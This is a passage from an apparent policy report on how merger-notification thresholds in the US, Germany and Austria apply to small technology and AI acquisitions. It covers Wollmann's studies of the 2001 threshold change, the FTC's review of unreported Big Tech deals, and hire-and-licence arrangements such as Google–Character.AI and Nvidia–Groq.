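After the threshold rose in 2001, total filings fell by about two-thirds. The agencies had investigated about 7.5% of the smaller mergers before the change, and they investigated fewer than 1% afterwards. They kept investigating nearly a fifth of the larger ones. An investigation here usually means that the Justice Department or the FTC looked more closely at a deal, which is well short of a lawsuit. The agencies could still legally challenge the smaller deals, but they hardly ever did once companies stopped sending them the information. The figure of 12 investigations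 outside the filing system is approximate, because Wollmann had only the Justice Department's count and doubled it to allow for the FTC's.

### More mergers between competitors

The number of mergers fell in both size groups, because the period before 2001 included the merger boom of the late 1990s. Wollmann therefore had to estimate how many mergers would have happened if the threshold had stayed the same. He separated "horizontal" mergers, in which buyer and target belong to the same industry, from all others. Horizontal mergers are the most likely to reduce competition, so their buyers had the most to gain from escaping notice.

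His method compares changes in three steps. It takes the change in horizontal mergers after 2001 and subtracts the change in other mergers of the same size. It does this for newly exempt deals and for never-exempt deals, then subtracts the second result from the first:

effect = (horizontal change − other change, newly exempt) − (horizontal change − other change, never exempt)

Wollmann measured the changes in logarithms, in which a difference of 0.10 is roughly 10%. In a version that leaves out deals above $150 million to make the two size groups more alike, the figure is 0.183 for newly exempt deals and −0.007 for larger, never-exempt deals, among which horizontal mergers grew no faster than others. The effect is the difference between the two figures, 0.190, or about 21% more horizontal mergers than expected.

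His main estimate of the count is 324 extra horizontal mergers a year. It is less stable than the percentage, falling to 235 without deals above $150 million and to 241 without purchases by software companies, which make up about a tenth of the newly exempt horizontal mergers. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) estimates that over $50 billion of output changed hands in ten years because of the new threshold.

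Wollmann's explanation is deterrence. Two competitors who know that the government will see their merger may never propose it. Once they no longer had to file, they could merge and hope the government didn't notice. If he is right, the number of deals an agency blocks is a poor measure of what a notification trigger achieves.

### Why the comparison points to a cause

The three-step comparison removes the effects of anything that influenced all mergers, all small mergers, or all horizontal mergers alike. A simple before-and-after comparison would prove little, because 2001 also brought a recession and a new administration in Washington. Any other explanation would have to involve something that increased small horizontal mergers after 2001 without affecting large horizontal mergers or small mergers between companies in different industries.

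The timing also supports an effect of the higher threshold, since small horizontal and non-horizontal mergers moved closely together before 2001 and separated soon after. If companies had simply replaced larger purchases with smaller ones to avoid review, the number of larger horizontal mergers would have fallen, but Wollmann found almost no change.

Wollmann's study provides much less evidence of harm. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers but disputes that they were harmful. Wollmann grouped companies into industries by four-digit code in the official classification, and these codes often cover far more than a real market. In 52 of 80 price-fixing indictments from the 1970s, according to an analysis Stapp cites, the four-digit industry was at least 100 times the size of the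 affected market. Many of the companies Wollmann counted as competitors may therefore never have competed.

Some of the extra mergers may also have been harmless deals that companies had previously avoided because of the cost and risk of a review. Paperwork alone cannot explain the difference, because deals between unrelated companies escaped it too. But a horizontal merger is more likely to lead to a long investigation, even if it is harmless, so some companies may have abandoned good deals. Wollmann wrote that the findings do not show which threshold is best.

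The agencies blocked about 13 mergers a year before the change and 9 a year after it, but these numbers are too small to tell whether the drop was due to the change or to chance.

A newer study, *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, compares industries with many newly exempt deals to industries with few, over two decades. It links the higher threshold to more same-industry deals and more deals by repeat buyers, as Wollmann's account would predict. It also links the higher threshold to larger deals, which exempting small ones would not obviously cause. The patterns differ sharply between goods and services, so an average for the whole economy probably hides a lot of variation.

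### Deals without a published price

Wollmann could sort a deal by size only if its price was public, so he had left out the deals without public prices. He returned to them in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023), where they made up 60% of a sample of more than 123,000. Researchers had generally assumed that companies did not publish these prices because the deals were too small to matter.

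He found the same pattern among deals without a published price. Horizontal and non-horizontal deals rose and fell together until 2001, then horizontal ones pulled ahead, by somewhat more than in the original study. By the end of the period, the ratio of deals without a published price to deals with one had also risen by nearly 50%. Companies may prefer to say little about deals they need not file, since an announcement could alert the authorities. They gain nothing with the authorities by hiding the price of a deal they must file, because the authorities already know it.

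Wollmann then estimated some of the missing prices from the total cash that listed companies spend on acquisitions each year, which American accounting rules require them to publish. If a company spent $60 million on two acquisitions and published a price of $25 million for one, the other must have cost about $35 million. Most of the prices he recovered were between $10 million and $100 million, so the companies would generally have had to report these deals under the original law. Including these deals more than doubled the estimate of the output affected by exempt horizontal mergers.

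Barrios and Wollmann used accounting data on listed American companies to estimate that undisclosed mergers totalled $2.3 trillion between 2002 and 2016. Their method works only for listed buyers that pay cash and make few undisclosed purchases in a year. OpenAI and many other AI companies have been private for most of their history and often pay in shares.

### Evidence of harm from dialysis clinics

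In *How to Get Away with Merger*, Wollmann studied whether missed mergers did damage in an industry where he could see almost every deal. He examined about 4,000 changes of ownership among American dialysis clinics from 1996 to 2017, only about half of which were reportable. Patients need treatment several times a week and use a clinic close to home, so a purchase worth a few million dollars can create a local monopoly.

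When companies reported a purchase that would have made a local market highly concentrated, the FTC made them sell clinics in almost 90% of cases. When they did not have to report such a purchase, the FTC almost never stepped in, even if the purchase left the market with one owner. After the unreported purchases that sharply increased concentration, survival rates fell by 2 percentage points, from 86%, and the share of patients who were hospitalized rose by 4 points, from 64%.

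Wollmann estimated that making every dialysis deal reportable would have brought benefits of about $2.1 billion and cost the government about $10 million. The calculation leaves out companies' filing costs, but those would have to be enormous to reverse the result. Evidence from hospitals is less clear. Hospital prices rose after mergers, but researchers found no average difference in price increases between reportable and non-reportable mergers.

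The dialysis study gives strong evidence that agencies miss deals that companies do not report, and this should hold in AI too. Its estimate of benefits does not carry over, because a clinic competes with other clinics within driving distance and Wollmann could measure how its patients fared. An AI start-up may have no product yet, and the harm from buying it may be that a rival model is never trained.

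### What five technology companies did not report

In February 2020 the FTC used its power to demand information to find out what Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft had bought without filing. It announced in September 2021 that the five companies had made 616 unreported purchases worth at least $1 million each between 2010 and 2019, excluding cases where they only hired staff or bought patents.

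About 65% of the purchases cost between $1 million and $25 million, so even a $25 million threshold would have missed about 400 of them. Where the companies knew how many people the target employed outside sales, more than half of the targets had ten or fewer. At least 39% of the targets whose age was known were less than five years old.

But 94 of the 616 deals, about 15%, were above the size-of-transaction threshold and still were not reported. The FTC explained that a deal over the threshold need not be reportable if it fails another test or meets an exemption, but its announcement did not break down the 94 by reason. Two reasons are likely under the rules. A start-up with few assets fails the size-of-person test unless its price is above the upper limit, and some foreign acquisitions are exempt. About a third of the companies bought were foreign.

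How companies calculate a price also affected which deals crossed the threshold. More than 79% of the purchases included later or conditional payments to founders and key staff. Counting these towards the price would have put nine more deals over the threshold, and counting the debts the buyer took over would have added three. These are small numbers, but when a company is bought mainly for its engineers, pay promised to staff can be much of what the buyer spends.

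The study covers only deals the companies did not report, so it does not provide a miss rate. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, and Commissioner Rohit Chopra nevertheless thought the number showed a need to change how the agency interpreted its rules, and possibly the Act, according to Hogan Lovells' *FTC publishes report summarizing findings from study of unreported Big Tech acquisitions* (2021).

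*Serial acquisitions* examines one such change, a trigger based on the combined value of a buyer's successive deals. For the five companies in the FTC's study and other leading technology buyers, the trigger would mainly have captured deals below the usual threshold and deals with incomplete price information. Few reviews would have happened sooner. This rule would cover small purchases by the largest buyers without requiring every small company to file.

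### Prices just below the threshold

If companies want to avoid review, some should price their deals just below the filing threshold. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma looked for this in the drug industry. They found that buyers were less likely to continue a drug project after a takeover if it overlapped with their own drugs. They estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions, and that these occurred disproportionately just below the HSR threshold.

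*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) summarises a cross-industry study by John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart, which found about 40% more deals than expected just below the threshold. These deals more often had contract terms that left room to adjust the price. Profit margins and share prices then rose at both the buyers and their competitors. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* likewise reports unusually high share returns for both. The competitors' gains suggest that the mergers did more than make the buyers more efficient, since that alone would normally hurt competitors.

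Wollmann was more cautious about using prices in this way. The Act forbids companies to manipulate a deal's value to avoid filing, and prices also cluster at round numbers. He counted 293 deals at exactly $50 million, but only 12 between $49.75 million and $49.95 million and 19 between $50.05 million and $50.25 million, so at that scale there is no sign of bunching just below the $50 million threshold. Since 2005 the threshold has changed every year, to amounts such as $133.9 million. A cluster just below one of those is harder to explain by a preference for round numbers.

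Both studies cover only deals with published prices, which are a minority, and neither can show that any particular company chose its price to avoid a filing. The drug study could also use public records of which projects developers continue. Researchers studying AI deals have no such record, because an AI company can drop a start-up's model after buying it without anyone outside knowing.

### What companies file and how often it matters

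Companies reported 2,006 deals in the year to September 2025, according to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. The number has stayed near 2,000 in most recent years, although it reached 3,520 in 2021. Excluding deals that could not lead to a second request, such as those with incomplete filings, leaves 1,944. One of the agencies looked more closely at 189 of these (9.7%) and sent second requests in 41, or 2.1% of the 1,944.

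The agencies sent second requests in four of the 19 deals above $10 billion, but in only four of the 542 below $300 million. Wollmann's results suggest that the duty to file itself discourages the worst small deals, so the low rate among small deals may not mean that their filings are a waste of time or that the threshold should be higher.

The agencies took action against 18 deals during the year, and companies had reported 16 of them. *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) cites FTC analysis suggesting that only 15% to 20% of American deals are reportable. If so, the other 80% or more led to only two actions. Unreported deals are smaller and probably less harmful on average, but the dialysis study makes it hard to believe that this explains the whole gap in enforcement.

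Filing also delays deals, though companies can ask the agencies to end the waiting period early. The agencies granted about 80% of these requests from 2016 to 2019, but suspended the practice in February 2021 and restored it only in February 2025. In the year to September 2025 they granted 265 of 911 requests.

### The 2025 form and the court case

The filing form determines what the agencies learn about deals that meet the thresholds. In February 2025 the FTC introduced a much longer form, its first complete revision since the 1970s. It required information on products still in development, supply relationships between the companies, their acquisitions in the previous five years, and people or investors who could influence decisions after the merger.

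These questions suited AI deals well. Answers about unfinished products could show that two companies were building competing models before either had sales, and answers about suppliers could show a dependence on the buyer's chips or cloud services. But the longer form could not help with deals that needed no filing.

The old form took companies 37 hours on average. The FTC estimated 105 hours for the new one, according to *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026), a paper from The App Association, a technology industry group. The Congressional Research Service gives 68 hours as the total, but that is probably the increase, since it is the difference between the other two figures. Companies made 3,851 separate filings in the year to September 2025, and 68 extra hours on each would come to about 260,000 hours a year. The government put the extra cost at $139.3 million a year in pay for executives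 and lawyers. That is less than 0.01% of the $2.5 trillion value of the deals reported that year, although companies with harmless deals would bear most of it.

Business groups including the US Chamber of Commerce sued, and on 12 February 2026 a federal court in Texas struck down the new form. The HSR Act lets the FTC ask for information that is "necessary and appropriate" to judge whether a deal may be illegal. The court read this to mean that the benefits must reasonably outweigh the costs, and held that the FTC had not shown they did. The agency had not named any illegal merger in 46 years that the new form would have stopped but the old one did not. About 92% of reported deals led to no investigation, so most companies would have paid to provide information that was not needed. The court also thought the FTC should have considered cheaper options, such as voluntary submissions or narrower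 second requests.

The demand for an example is hard to meet, because an agency that lets a harmful merger through because the form collected too little information will often never learn of its mistake. But the FTC had little to offer in place of an example, and it had asked every company that filed to do the extra work, however unlikely its deal was to cause harm.

An appeals court refused on 19 March 2026 to keep the longer form in force while it considered the FTC's appeal. Companies now use the old form but may choose the new one. Six days later the FTC and the Justice Department asked the public how to improve the notification form. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) also raised the possibility of new rules for hire-and-licence deals and for investments that only later convert into voting shares. In May the FTC asked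 the appeals court to pause the case and said it aimed to propose any new rules by the end of the year. In *Pre-2025 HSR rules to stay in place for now* (2026), DLA Piper expected the old form to remain in use into 2027, because a proposal must go through public comment before it can take effect.

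## Hiring the team and licensing the technology: AI deals outside US merger filing

The thresholds in the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act apply only when a buyer acquires voting shares, assets or a controlling interest in an unincorporated business. A company can often get a start-up's people and technology without acquiring any of these. Since 2024 Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have done so, in deals worth up to about $20 billion.

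### How the deal is built

An "acquihire" used to mean buying a small, usually failing start-up for its staff. Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026) describes how large technology companies now hire a start-up's founders and core team and license its technology, which still belongs to what the law firm calls "effectively a shell company". Lawyers often call this a "reverse acquihire".

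The deal usually has four parts:

- The start-up licenses its code, models or chip designs to the buyer for a large fee. The licence is non-exclusive, so the start-up can keep using the technology and license it to others, including the buyer's competitors.
- The buyer offers jobs to the people it wants, and the start-up releases them from any contract terms that would stop them from leaving.
- The start-up passes much of the fee on to its investors, and often to employees who own shares.
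- The company carries on with its name, its products and the remaining staff.

The buyer needs the licence as well as the people because the start-up owns the code and could sue if its former engineers rebuilt the system for a new employer. Investors are paid because they would otherwise own shares in a company that had just lost its best people. In its 2024 deal with Inflection, Microsoft paid $620 million for the licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring, according to the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors.

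### Why the companies do not file

The buyer acquires no shares. The investors get their money from the start-up, and the buyer never holds their stock.

CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, argues in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2026) that hiring people is not an acquisition of assets either. It relies on a line in the Clayton Act of 1914, the main US merger law, under which human labour is not an article of commerce. Congress wrote that line to protect trade unions, so it supports the argument only indirectly. But the conclusion is hard to dispute, since a company does not own employees who are free to resign.

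An exclusive licence can count as the purchase of an asset, because the owner gives up the right to use the technology or license it to anyone else. *Comment for the Record* (Hedger, 2026), written for the trade association NetChoice, accepts this but opposes any new filing duty. FTC staff have held since at least 1999 that non-exclusive licences do not count as asset purchases. CCIA cites a 2008 staff opinion that a licence must work like a transfer of title to count, and that two non-reportable licences do not become reportable when combined. Such opinions are informal advice and do not prevent the FTC from changing its position.

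These deals therefore stay out of the filing system because their licences are non-exclusive. If the licences had been exclusive, the fees in the cases below would have been far above the threshold above which the target's size no longer matters. Yet the difference between the two kinds of licence may be small in practice once the people who can develop the technology work for the licensee, because a competitor could ask for the same licence but would get the code without the team that wrote it.

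The agencies can still challenge a hire-and-licence deal under the Clayton Act, as they can any unreported merger, but the companies don't have to notify the government in advance and wait for an answer.

### Character.AI, Windsurf and Groq

Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play fictional characters and trained its own language models. In August 2024 Google hired both founders and about 30 of the company's roughly 130 employees, and took a non-exclusive licence to its models. Press reports put the payment at about $2.7 billion. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in its previous funding round. Character.AI kept its app and users, and said it would rely more on other companies' models.

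The case of Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool, shows how much the form of a deal matters. In the first half of 2025 OpenAI was negotiating to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, a purchase large enough to require a filing. The talks failed, and in July Google paid a reported $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence. Google took no shares, but it hired the chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and a few dozen researchers and engineers. The product, customers and most of the roughly 250 employees stayed behind, and three days later Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools, agreed to buy what remained.

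Groq designs chips for inference, which means running trained models. Under an agreement announced in December 2025, Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired the founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross, the chief operating officer, Sunny Madra, and others. Reuters gives the price as $17 billion. *Warren, Blumenthal Question Whether NVIDIA's $20 Billion Groq Deal* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) puts it at $20 billion and calls the deal Nvidia's largest to date. An Nvidia spokesperson quoted by the news site Catenaa said that the company "did not acquire Groq", which remained a separate business.

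Groq was valued at $7 billion before the deal, Xu Chao reports for Wallstreetcn. Nvidia therefore paid 2.4 to 2.9 times the value of the whole company for a licence that leaves Groq free to supply Nvidia's competitors. A buyer is unlikely to pay that much for shared access to the technology alone. The price makes more sense if Nvidia was also paying for the team and to keep it from working elsewhere, but this evidence is circumstantial, since Nvidia may have expected to earn more from the designs than Groq could.

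### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares the labelled data that developers use to train models. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work, and a small group of colleagues went with him. As in the other deals, Scale passed the money on to its shareholders, who also kept the rest of the company.

Unlike Google and Nvidia, which paid licence fees, Meta bought shares in Scale AI. The shares were non-voting, so the deal fell outside the HSR Act, as Amazon's and Google's holdings in Anthropic do. A licence fee is a single payment that leaves no ownership link, but the shares gave Meta a lasting interest in a supplier that also handled confidential training data for its competitors. Google, reportedly Scale's largest customer, made plans to leave, and OpenAI wound down its work with the company.

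A related structure uses convertible securities, which the holder can later exchange for voting shares. The duty to file arises only at the exchange. The FTC and the Justice Department wrote in March 2026 that the deal may already have removed a competitor by then. Even Hedger accepts that this could deserve attention in narrow cases where the buyer gets immediate control in practice.

### Two ways to require a filing

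The FTC could widen what counts as acquiring an asset. It might treat a licence as exclusive if the start-up can no longer realistically use the technology, or treat the licence and the hiring as one transaction. But it would be difficult to write a test that companies can apply before they sign. The law firm Davis Polk expects definitional problems, because a loose rule would cover many ordinary licences and hires. CCIA objects in particular to asking whether a deal "functionally resembles" an acquisition or whether the employees are the "core" of a business, since filing duties depend on objective tests.

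A numerical rule, such as a threshold for the share of staff who move, would be easier to apply, but the known deals show that the number is hard to choose. About 66% of the employees of Adept, another AI start-up, joined Amazon in June 2024, so a threshold of half would have caught that deal. It would have missed Character.AI (about 23%) and Windsurf (lower still), where a few people mattered far more than their number suggests.

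A filing test that compares the licence fee with the start-up's last valuation would work better for these cases. Google paid about 2.7 times Character.AI's valuation and about twice Windsurf's, and Nvidia paid at least 2.4 times Groq's. An ordinary licence rarely costs more than the company granting it is worth. The test would be weaker for struggling start-ups, which may sell for less than their last valuation, and companies could avoid it by moving money from the fee into the new employees' pay.

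The other route already exists in rule 801.90 of the HSR regulations. Under this rule, the agencies disregard any transaction or device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply", and apply the Act to the substance of the deal. The agencies have to show that the companies chose the structure to avoid filing, and that the deal is in substance an acquisition the Act covers.

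Purpose is hard to prove because companies have other reasons to make these deals. A buyer that wants only the researchers avoids taking on the start-up's product, debts and lawsuits. Researchers hired directly may also stay longer. CCIA cites biotechnology research finding that inventors whose start-ups are acquired are 20% more likely to leave the acquirer. CCIA also argues that the rule does not apply when companies combine two non-reportable steps for legitimate business reasons, and it quotes the law firm HSF Kramer's opinion that no precedent supports using the rule against acquihires in general.

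That reading comes from an interested party, and no court has tested it on a deal of this kind. Internal documents could decide a case, for instance if they showed that executives chose a licence over a purchase after comparing the two because the licence needed no review. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) suggests that companies consider recording why they did not file if the deal would have met the thresholds as an asset purchase.

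Even a successful case might not deter many buyers. At the current daily rate, a company that breaches the HSR Act for a full year faces a maximum penalty of about $20 million, roughly 0.1% of what Nvidia reportedly agreed to pay in the Groq deal.

### The FTC's position in 2026

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Bloomberg in January 2026 that the agency was beginning to examine these deals to make sure they were not an attempt to get around merger review (*US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says*). He thought no single rule could settle when a talent deal becomes a reportable acquisition, but he left open the possibility of guidance in the following months (Mintz, *AI Acquihires Under Fire*).

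Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, raised a different concern, that companies may hire skilled people to keep them from competitors rather than to make use of them. He called this "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor". In February a group of Democratic senators asked the FTC and the Justice Department to investigate the deals, and to block or reverse any that were effectively mergers.

By March the FTC was considering rule changes after all. In their request for public comment, the two agencies reported an "uptick" in unreported deals that in practice eliminated a competitor, some of which had left the start-up "intact but not competitively viable". They asked whether the current rules adequately cover licences and acquihires, and they were evaluating changes that could reach some non-exclusive licences. The next day the FTC's top antitrust official said that reverse acquihires appear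 designed solely to avoid merger reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). If the FTC could prove that about a particular deal, it would have the first half of a case under rule 801.90.

The agencies received more than 50 comments on the request by the May deadline (Haynes Boone, 2026). CCIA pointed out that the agencies had brought no enforcement action against any deal of this kind, and argued that they had twice used their broadest investigative powers on the subject and found no systemic harm. Neither investigation supports that argument well, because the FTC's study of unreported technology purchases covered only the period before the multibillion-dollar deals began and left out pure hiring, and its other study was about cloud partnerships.

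In June Ferguson told MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulators, that the FTC had become better at learning of these deals before they close and asking for information early, but was still studying whether its tools were sufficient. This is the FTC's own account and includes no figures. The agency has to find these deals itself because companies are not required to report them.

Ferguson also told companies, "You don't need to do this anymore", promising quick treatment for lawful deals. According to Consilium Law, he has attributed the structures to the Biden administration's aggressive merger enforcement. That may explain the Character.AI deal, but Nvidia made its Groq deal 11 months after the administration changed. In August 2026, Wallstreetcn reported that Nvidia was planning to pay $6 billion to license the models of Poolside, an AI developer, invest another $1 billion and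 hire more than 100 of its staff. Companies evidently still see advantages in the structure under the new administration.

The Justice Department opened an inquiry into the Groq deal soon after the announcement and sent Nvidia a formal demand for information, according to New York Times reporting summarized in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officials are asking whether Nvidia chose the structure to avoid merger review. They could seek a fine but are unlikely to make Nvidia unwind the deal, and they may find no wrongdoing. The press reported in 2025 that the department was asking the same question about Google's deal with Character.AI.

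The FTC does not seem to have proposed a new rule by early December. Until one takes effect, hire-and-licence deals remain outside the filing system unless the agencies win a case under rule 801.90.

### Exits, free movement and the start-ups afterwards

Founders and investors defend the deals mainly as a way to exit a start-up. Most start-ups fail, and few list on a stock market. Hedger cites a survey in which 58% of American founders hoped to sell their company and 17% hoped to list it. A hire-and-licence deal pays investors, who can put the money into other start-ups, and moves engineers from a struggling company to one that can afford their work. CCIA calls this a "soft landing" and warns that a filing duty would make investors less willing to fund young companies.

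The other defence is that people are free to change jobs. Employees gain when large companies compete for them, and the FTC itself acts against contracts that restrict their movement. Proskauer lists two recent settlements over unlawful no-hire and noncompete agreements. It seems inconsistent for the FTC to then treat employees' departures as a harm.

This second argument is strong against a ban on the hiring but much weaker against a duty to notify. Employees could still resign and join a competitor without a filing. The rule would apply when the buyer also pays the start-up a large sum for a licence. It would still cause difficulty, since staff who know that their leaders are going might leave during a wait of 30 days or more.

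The soft-landing argument fits some deals better than others. Character.AI, Windsurf and Groq were not failing companies whose work would otherwise have been lost. Character.AI had millions of users, although training its own models was expensive. Windsurf had growing revenue, and another company had been ready to buy the whole company for $3 billion. Investors had valued Groq at $7 billion only months before Nvidia's deal.

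The benefits have also been uneven. At Windsurf, some employees whom Google did not hire stood to receive little or nothing until Cognition bought the company and gave them a share of the proceeds. In October 2026 two former Groq shareholders sued the company's directors in Delaware, alleging that the directors handed over the technology and the engineers without a shareholder vote or an attempt to get the best price (Law360, *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*). A sale of the company would normally have required that vote. No court has ruled on the claim yet, but it casts some doubt on the argument that these deals are good for investors.

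The start-ups have fared differently. Character.AI still runs its chatbots, but by 2025 it was building them mainly on open models trained by others, so one developer of large models had left the field. Windsurf's product survived under Cognition, which within weeks laid off 30 people and offered to pay the other 200 or so to leave. Scale AI cut about 14% of its employees a month after Meta's investment. Groq has done best. It still sells cloud computing services and has announced a $350 million funding round, but Nvidia took part, so the round is weak evidence of Groq's independence from Nvidia.

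Little evidence so far supports Meador's worry that the buyers would shelve what they paid for. Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini, Google's main family of models. In August 2026 Nvidia announced it had begun full production of a Groq-branded inference product. Ferguson told MLex that AI companies are more likely to buy technology to improve their products than to eliminate a competitor, though he said he would act on documents that showed otherwise.

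A government tracking concentration can be only partly reassured when the buyer puts a start-up's team and technology to productive use. Character.AI's language research and much of Groq's chip design moved into two of the largest companies in the industry and made them stronger. Nobody knows whether either start-up would have become a serious competitor on its own, but a filing would have let officials ask while the team was still in place.

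## Transaction-value thresholds in Germany and Austria

In hire-and-licence deals, buyers have paid billions for the people and technology of start-ups with few sales. Since 2017, Germany and Austria have used high deal value as a trigger for merger notification.

A high deal value triggers notification under German or Austrian law only if the target is also significantly active in the country. This requirement kept Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI out of review in Germany. The German government now wants to relax it, and its bill includes estimates of what each filing costs companies and officials.

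### The tests of 2017

A deal that fails the ordinary turnover test still needs a filing if it meets all four conditions in one of these columns.

| Condition | Germany | Austria |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide turnover of all the companies combined | over €500 million | over €300 million |
| Turnover in the country | one company over €50 million | all companies combined over €15 million |
| Value of the deal | over €400 million | over €200 million |
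| Activity of the target | significant in Germany | significant in Austria |

Germany's ordinary turnover test has the same first two conditions as its transaction-value test, but also requires a second company with German sales above €17.5 million. Large technology companies easily meet the first two conditions, so when one of them buys a start-up, whether the deal meets the transaction-value test depends on the price and on what the start-up does in Germany.

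Suppose a buyer with €2 billion of German sales pays €600 million for a start-up with €3 million of German sales. The start-up sells too little to meet the turnover test, but the price exceeds the €400 million threshold, so the companies must notify the deal if the start-up is significantly active in Germany. At a price of €300 million, they would not have to file in Germany but might have to in Austria.

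The German federal government's *Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026), a bill to amend the competition act, gives the reasoning behind the test. A market leader has good reason to buy a company whose new product could disrupt the market, and the government regards a price above €400 million for a company with low sales as a strong sign that such disruption may be coming.

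Google's purchase of DeepMind would have slightly exceeded today's German value threshold, since the reported price of $600 million was about €440 million in early 2014. But DeepMind was a British research company with nothing on sale, so it would probably have failed the condition on activity in Germany.

### What counts as the price

German law counts toward a deal's value everything of monetary value that the seller receives from the buyer in connection with the deal, plus any debts the buyer takes over. The German and Austrian competition authorities explain the details in joint guidance, last revised in 2022. Payments that depend on later results also count, at their estimated present value.

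If a buyer pays €300 million in cash and €50 million in shares, takes over €20 million of debt, and promises a bonus worth an estimated €40 million if the product succeeds, the deal is worth €410 million, which is over the German threshold of €400 million. A slightly more pessimistic forecast for the product would put it under. This uncertainty matters only for deals near the threshold, and the largest AI deals are far above it.

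For a minority stake, the transaction value is what the buyer pays for the stake. An investor that pays €300 million for 10% of an AI developer stays below Germany's €400 million threshold, although the price implies that the whole company is worth €3 billion.

The thresholds may miss staff pay. The law counts what the seller receives, so salaries and bonuses promised to engineers who join the buyer would normally not count towards the transaction value.

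The value threshold also applies to more kinds of deal in Germany than it would under EU law, because the German definition of a concentration is wider. It includes buying 25% of a company's capital or votes, and any other corporate link that gives the buyer "competitively significant influence" without control. Meta's 49% of Scale AI would count as a concentration even though the shares carry no votes. Amazon's and Google's smaller stakes in Anthropic would count only if, together with their other rights, they gave that kind of influence.

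### How many deals the price brings in

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, has received about 875 merger filings a year since January 2021, according to the German government. About 30 a year, or 3.4%, are made only because of the transaction-value threshold.

That is only a tenth of what the European Commission's staff had expected from an EU threshold more than twice as high. The comparison is rough, because Germany's turnover test covers more deals and leaves fewer for the transaction-value threshold. If the buyer is large enough, buying a target with €17.5 million of German sales already requires a filing, while the EU tests apply only if the second company has at least €100 million of EU sales. A strict reading of "significantly active" may also have kept the number down.

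Germany and Austria had cleared all of these filings without conditions by the time of the Commission staff's 2021 evaluation, and the Federal Cartel Office is not known to have prohibited one since. The government's fee estimates imply about ten in-depth reviews a year across all German filings, just over 1% of the total.

The figures leave out deals that the value threshold deterred and what happens after one authority refers a deal to another. They therefore don't prove that the threshold catches harmless deals, although critics can read them that way.

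In November 2020, for example, Facebook (now Meta) agreed to buy Kustomer, an American maker of customer-service software, for a reported $1 billion. The companies notified the deal in Austria, apparently because of its price. Austria referred it to the European Commission under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, as a country may still do if its own law covers the deal. In January 2022 the Commission cleared the purchase on condition that Meta keep its messaging channels open to competing customer-service software for ten years. The deal fell below the EU turnover thresholds, so the Commission could not have reviewed it without Austria's filing and referral.

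### Meta, Adobe and the meaning of "significantly active"

Germany did not join Austria's referral. In December 2021, the Federal Cartel Office decided that Meta also had to notify its purchase of Kustomer in Germany. Meta did so and received clearance in February 2022, but challenged the filing requirement in court.

The dispute was about the deal's link to Germany. International law requires such a link before a country can review a deal between foreign companies, and in the value test the target's activity there provides it. Kustomer sold its software to businesses, few of them German, but those businesses' customers included people in Germany, whose enquiries and data passed through Kustomer's systems.

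The Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court, which hears appeals against the Federal Cartel Office, ruled for Meta in 2022. In February 2025 it again read the value threshold narrowly, in two rulings on earlier purchases by the software company Adobe. The court reasoned that lawmakers wrote the test for companies whose sales do not yet reflect their importance. In its view, if a target already sells an established product, low German sales fairly measure its position there, even if the purchase price is high.

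On 17 June 2025 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, decided the Meta case the other way. It held that the value threshold is very broad and excludes only targets whose activity in Germany is marginal. A company can be active in Germany without customers based there if another feature of its service links it to German markets and could affect competition in them. In Kustomer's case, the possibility of using data on customers in Germany, even indirectly, was enough.

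The Kustomer ruling should make more AI deals notifiable under German law. Many AI developers sell model access to other companies, which build the models into products that people in Germany use. A developer with few German clients of its own could meet the requirement of substantial operations in Germany through those products' users.

The German government wants authorities to keep measuring a target's activity in Germany by a standard that is usual in the industry and hard to manipulate. For digital services, this is mainly the number of monthly users, though the amount and importance of the data they share can also count. The target's sales rarely count, because the test is meant for companies without them. Research in Germany can be enough if it is aimed at a future product, even if the company has no customers yet. An American AI start-up with a laboratory in Munich might therefore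 meet the condition before it releases anything.

### Why Germany could not review Microsoft and OpenAI

The wider reading did not cover companies that had no connection with Germany at the time of the deal. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, reportedly $1 billion, and invested much more later. In November 2023 the Federal Cartel Office concluded that it could not review the partnership.

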